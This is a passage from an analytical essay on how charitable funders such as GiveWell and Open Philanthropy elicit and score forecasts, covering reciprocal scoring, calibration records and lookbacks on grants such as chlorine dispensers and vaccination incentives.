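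In the plan, participants first read an information packet, which includes GiveWell's own analysis, and make a forecast. They then see summaries of the other forecasts, discuss them online and in video calls, and forecast again, possibly more than once, as in a Delphi exercise. The institute also interviews people who gave especially good reasons. GiveWell may comment on forecasts that seem to miss something. The packet and comments should catch misunderstandings, but they also anchor everyone to the same analysis. If the panel's forecast ends up near GiveWell's figure, it will support that figure less than the same forecast from people who had never seen it.

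GiveWell predicted a 40% chance that the pooled expert forecast would differ from its own best guess by at least 20%, and a 20% chance that it would differ by at least 50%. These are relative differences, so if the best guess is a reduction of 8%, GiveWell thought there was a 60% chance that the panel's forecast would fall between 6.4% and 9.6%, and a 20% chance that it would be 4% or lower, or 12% or higher. It therefore expected the panel mostly to agree with it, and thought a figure anywhere near Kremer and colleagues' 28% was unlikely. It also gave a 60% chance of recruiting at least ten specialists, the people it most wanted.

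The part of the exercise hosted on the Social Science Prediction Platform took about 20 minutes and closed in February 2026. Britt and colleagues' listing there gives no results. It offers lottery-based payments for accurate forecasts, but the trial is hypothetical, so there is no outcome to compare the forecasts with.

### Reciprocal scoring

The institute's proposal suggested reciprocal scoring for such questions. Under this method, an organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. The organiser can score the predictions as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting for a trial.

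The method is meant to reward honest effort. Suppose the payment falls with

(r − M)²

where r is the person's answer and M is the other group's median. The answer with the best expected payment is the person's average expectation of M. If the person thinks the other group will be right on average, with errors as likely to be too high as too low by the same amount, then their best prediction of M is their own estimate of the true reduction in deaths. They can improve it by reading the trials carefully, because they expect the other group to do the same.

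That reasoning fails when the groups share an error. If the true reduction is 8%, but both groups accept Kremer and colleagues' analysis, their medians might be 27% and 28%. Nearly everyone would then predict the other group's median to within a couple of percentage points and earn close to the full payment, while being about 20 points from the truth. Shared optimism about interventions would have the same effect, and evidence from the prediction platform suggests that skilled forecasters may well be optimistic in this way.

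Reciprocal scoring can also penalise someone for knowing more than the others. A researcher with unpublished data might believe that the reduction is only 4%, but expect the other group, who haven't seen the data, to say 9%. The researcher would then score better by predicting 9%. Sharing evidence with both groups before they answer reduces this problem, but makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

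A range for the other group's median is also a poor substitute for a range for the true effect. A forecaster might be 90% sure that the other group's median will be between 7% and 11%, but need a range of 1% to 22% to be equally sure of including the true reduction. A model needs the wider range, so the organiser has to ask for it separately.

An organiser can test reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes will become known, by paying some people for predicting the outcome and others for predicting another group's median forecast. If both sets of forecasts are equally accurate, reciprocal scoring has motivated people about as well as scoring against the real outcome would. Its forecasts could still be wrong on a question where the same trials have misled both groups.

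### Checking the panel against real results

Another approach pairs a question that may never be answered with a related one that soon will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted the result of a randomised trial on whether language models help people do laboratory biology, and estimated the risk of a catastrophic human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The institute wanted to see whether forecasters who predicted the trial result more accurately held different views about the outbreak risk, but warned that its comparisons between groups of forecasters were noisy because the groups were small.

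For chlorination, the related question could be how many people use the treated water. GiveWell's *January 2026 updates* (2026) describes a pilot trial in two Nigerian states that will measure use of automatic chlorination devices. Suppose an expert predicts a 10% reduction in deaths, assuming that 60% of families will drink the water, and the pilot finds that 35% do. If the benefit is proportional to use, the expert's estimate should fall to about 5.8%. The pilot can correct that part of the forecast even though it is too small to measure the effect on deaths.

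If GiveWell later funds a trial that measures deaths, the result could also show which experts' estimates were closest. *Water meta analysis* estimates that a trial would need tens of thousands of children to detect a 10% reduction in deaths. With a death rate of 1% a year, a trial that randomised individual children would need to follow about 30,000 in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Randomising whole villages would usually raise that number.

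Even a trial of that size would settle only the largest disagreements between experts. If the true reduction were 10%, 95% of such trials would give estimates between about 3% and 16%. A result in that range would be strong evidence against a reduction of 28%, but it could not reliably show whether one expert's estimate of 6% or another's of 11% was closer to the truth.

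## How funders' own forecasts have turned out

Funders can check some of their predictions without waiting for a large trial. Grantmakers often forecast whether a charity will hire staff, reach a target or finish on time, and they learn the outcomes within a few years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and GiveWell have published results for such forecasts. GiveWell has also recalculated how much good several of its past grants did.

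### Open Philanthropy's record

When Open Philanthropy's staff recommended a grant, they could add predictions to its write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples such as an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew a grant. The person who investigated the grant usually marked its predictions true or false later.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Just over half, 382, had come true.

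| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

The stated probabilities were close to how often the events happened, except at the highest probabilities, where only five of eight forecasts came true. If those eight events were independent and each had a 95% chance of happening, the chance that three or more wouldn't happen would be less than 1%. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but eight forecasts are too few to show how overconfident staff are when they feel nearly certain.

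The average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits it into miscalibration, resolution and base-rate uncertainty:

0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the stated probability and the share of predictions that came true. Resolution could have been as high as 0.25, so 0.037 is low. A forecaster would get about the same resolution by sorting the predictions into two equal groups, with 69% coming true in one and 31% in the other. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, and perfect calibration would have improved the staff's score only to 0.213.

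A decision maker at Open Philanthropy could therefore treat a forecast of 70% as roughly a 70% chance, but the forecasts separated successes from failures only weakly. Muehlhauser attributes this low resolution to a lack of research on each question, since staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Staff also didn't seem to become more accurate over time.

For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 on the same scale, and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, averaged 0.15. These groups answered different questions and could update their forecasts as news came in, while Open Philanthropy's staff made each forecast only once.

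In a comment on Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Forum post, a reader noticed small errors in the direction of overconfidence at both ends of the range: unlikely events happened more often than forecast, and likely events less often. Prieto then pooled the forecasts into two groups, above and below 50%, and found weak evidence that staff were overconfident in general.

### GiveWell's record

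GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts that its researchers made from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. The errors resemble those in Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Events that GiveWell gave a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, and 25% of them happened. Events that it gave more than a 50% chance happened slightly less often than it expected. GiveWell describes this as pessimism about unlikely events and optimism about likely ones. Both are forms of overconfidence, because the probabilities were too far from 50%.

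GiveWell describes its score as reasonable but doesn't give the score or the number of forecasts in each group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pattern is due to chance.

The review also showed that GiveWell and the charities it funds are often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts were about GiveWell's own future analysis, and it couldn't score them on time because it hadn't done the analysis. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a chlorine dispenser programme to be at least 6 to 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. By the deadline it had too little new data to update the estimate. When it later updated it, the result was lower than that, so the forecast was wrong.

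GiveWell planned to repeat the review at the end of 2024 and every year after, but it doesn't appear to have published another. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often forecast grant results, but the 2022 figures seem to be the latest it has released.

### How these records could mislead

At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, often after asking the charity what had happened. This gives the scorer some discretion. One prediction gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. If the expert calls the work "good, and in places excellent", the scorer has to decide whether that counts. The Brier score is 0.06 if it does and 0.56 if it doesn't. Many such decisions could improve the record without anyone cheating.

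Of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, staff had left 487 unscored, mainly because the grants were still active and might be renewed. They had marked another 115 as "not assessed", for example because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. Of the scored forecasts, 51% came true. Including the 487 would have raised that share to 71% if all of them had come true, or lowered it to 31% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but grants that a funder may renew have probably gone better than most, so the scored forecasts may not be typical.

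At GiveWell, late projects could distort the record in the opposite direction. If a forecast can't be scored until a project finishes, an early review will over-represent projects that ran on time.

Forecasters can also look accurate by making only easy forecasts, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Open Philanthropy's staff chose what to predict, and the forum commenters worried that staff would choose the easy or unimportant parts of a grant. This freedom to choose may also explain why longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, since staff could avoid the distant events that seemed hardest to predict.

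However, easy questions should have produced many confident, correct forecasts. About a third of the scored forecasts were between 40% and 60%, and fewer than a fifth were above 80% or at 20% or below. Staff may instead have chosen questions because they were unsure of the answers, which would make their resolution look worse than on a random set of questions.

Comparing GiveWell's forecasts with a baseline would help to separate the difficulty of the questions from the skill of the forecasters. In 2024, GiveWell began posting some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. If people who know little about a grant can forecast its results as well as GiveWell's researchers, either the question is easy or the researchers' extra knowledge isn't helping.

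Having someone else choose the questions would also help. One forum commenter suggested that a colleague read each write-up and ask for predictions on the points that matter most to the decision. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying something similar, but that a colleague needs a lot of background to write good questions and investigators have little time to provide it. Outside scorers would face the same problem, and much of the information is confidential.

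### Milestones and effect sizes

Even perfect forecasts of a charity's milestones would be weak evidence that a cost-effectiveness model is accurate. Suppose the charity in the invented chlorination example reaches every child on time and within budget, as the funder forecast. If chlorine cuts deaths by 5% instead of expert B's median of 10%, each death averted costs $3,000 instead of $1,500, well above the funder's limit of $2,000.

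An average Brier score also gives every forecast the same weight, so a prediction that a charity will hire two people counts as much as one that its programme will work. Prieto similarly notes in his slides that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

The dispenser grant shows that a forecast can come true even when the model is badly wrong. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant scores 13 forecasts with an average probability of 65%, of which seven (54%) came true. The forecasts about monitoring data were the most accurate, with six of seven correct. One of these was that the share of people using chlorine in new areas would be within 10% of the share in existing areas. GiveWell marked it true because the charity's monitoring gave similar figures for both. Independent surveyors later found that far fewer people were using the dispensers than the monitoring had suggested.

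### Looking back at the dispenser grant

In a lookback, GiveWell updates a past grant's cost-effectiveness model with what it has learned since, usually after two or three years. This tests more of the model than checking a list of milestones does.

In January 2022, GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Evidence Action, a charity, to run chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The September 2025 lookback compares its expectations with what happened in the first two years:

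| Input | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost | $30.9 million | $28.5 million |
| Dispensers | 51,033 | 52,758 |
| People drinking treated water each year | 4.7 million | 3.7 million |

Evidence Action had installed slightly more dispensers than planned, for less money. But fewer people used them than expected, so GiveWell lowered its estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness from 7 to 5 times that of cash transfers. Its estimate of deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 fell from 2,300 to about 1,900.

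The figure of 3.7 million was partly a guess. A survey in Kenya suggested that about 40% fewer people used the dispensers than Evidence Action's monitoring had shown. GiveWell had no such evidence for Uganda and Malawi, so it assumed a 25% difference there and described that figure as extremely rough.

The real difference was much larger. Independent surveyors found only about a third as many users in Uganda and Malawi as GiveWell had estimated, fewer than 2 million instead of 5 million. In February 2026, GiveWell explained that it would not renew the grant in those two countries because it expected a renewal to be about twice as cost-effective as cash transfers, below its threshold of 8 times. In the lookback, GiveWell had expected a renewal to be more cost-effective than the original grant, which also had to pay for new offices and dispensers. Its estimate that the original grant was 5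 times as cost-effective as cash transfers was therefore probably much too high.

GiveWell attributes the overcount to several small errors. Evidence Action's own staff tested the water by comparing its shade of pink with a colour wheel. When the charity began requiring photographs of the tests, the measured chlorination rate fell by 20 percentage points. Staff also seem to have visited households that were more likely to use the dispensers, since 66% of the people they surveyed said they used them, compared with about 30% in the independent survey. Five errors that each inflate an estimate by 25% together roughly triple it.

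Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* blames the charity's mistake on a lack of independence between the people running the programme and those collecting the data. Leading researchers had reviewed the monitoring method at the start, but the charity says it didn't keep adequate safeguards as the method changed. An elicitation panel that relied on the monitoring data would have made the same mistake.

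The independent survey cost a little over $900,000, about 1.4% of the grant. GiveWell says it made a mistake by not paying for such a check earlier, and its recent safe water grants all include external surveys.

### Other lookbacks

Some grants have turned out better than expected. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers $17 million in funding for New Incentives, a charity that pays parents in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell had expected the grant to avert 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900. The cost per child enrolled was about $20 instead of $40, which GiveWell attributes to larger scale, efforts to cut costs and a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency. It has not worked out how much each contributed.

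GiveWell lowered its estimate of the deaths averted by a grant to Helen Keller Intl, which supports vitamin A campaigns in Nigeria, from 2,200 to 450. New data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received supplements without the campaigns. GiveWell remains highly uncertain about how common the deficiency is.

Lookbacks can contain mistakes too. Twelve days after publishing these two lookbacks in July 2025, GiveWell found an error in how it had calculated New Incentives' cost per death averted. The correction raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all $120 million it had directed to the charity from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

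Two later lookbacks broadly confirmed the original estimates. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Provinces there distributed nets at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare the survival of children born just before and just after a campaign. They estimated that the campaigns cut child deaths by about 25%, close to the original prediction. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things may have changed at the same time.

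The other lookback covered grants to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities with the drug in stock rose from about half to 90%. Stocks of several medicines that the project didn't target also rose, but more slowly. This suggests that the project helped, but the government already wanted to increase supply and might have achieved much of the increase without the project.

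### New measurements and old judgments

In most of these lookbacks, GiveWell measured how many people a programme reached and what it cost, but not how many deaths it prevented.

| Grant | What GiveWell checked with new data | What still rests on older evidence or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives | Cost per child enrolled | Effect of the payments on deaths |
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A deficiency and supplement use without campaigns | Effect of supplements on deaths |
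| Chlorine dispensers | Costs, number of dispensers and number of users | Effect of chlorine on deaths, and the usual death rate |
| Bed nets | Child deaths before and after campaigns | How much of the difference the nets caused |
| Amoxicillin supply | Share of facilities with the drug | What the government would have done alone |

GiveWell estimated that New Incentives averted 7,900 deaths, for example, by combining new cost and enrolment data with a model that relies partly on an older trial. If the vaccinations prevent fewer deaths than the model assumes, both the original and the revised estimates are too high.

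Some changes in a lookback also come from GiveWell changing its mind. Between the dispenser grant and its lookback, GiveWell removed one control group from its analysis of chlorination trials, which lowered the pooled reduction in under-five deaths from 14% to 12%. It also increased its deduction for doubts about the trials from 20% to 25%. Together, these changes lowered the effect from about 11% to 9%, before GiveWell adjusted for local conditions. Other changes raised the estimate, such as GiveWell lowering its figure for the share of people in Kenya who would treat their water without the programme from 22% to 10%, partly because of new data. Although some individual changes were large, the modelling changes and updates from routine monitoring roughly cancelled out overall.

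The effect of chlorine on deaths remains a major uncertainty in the lookback. GiveWell's best guess is that the programme cut under-five deaths by about 6%, with quartiles of 3% and 10%.

Lookbacks could also help with the optimizer's curse, because they are one of the few ways a funder can see how large its errors are. The estimate of deaths averted rose by 84% for New Incentives and fell by 80% for Helen Keller Intl. But a few grants are too small a sample to estimate the typical error, especially as GiveWell chose the first grants to review partly for their size and their relevance to upcoming decisions. These changes also leave out errors in inputs that GiveWell hasn't checked, so its true errors may be larger.

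Funders could learn more from each lookback if they recorded ranges for the main inputs when they made the grant. In 2022, GiveWell could have asked several people for their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a question such as: "If independent surveyors visit every household in a random sample of villages in 2025, what share will have chlorine from a dispenser in their drinking water?" The later survey would have tested an input that determined the grant's cost-effectiveness, and shown whether anyone's range had included such a low figure.
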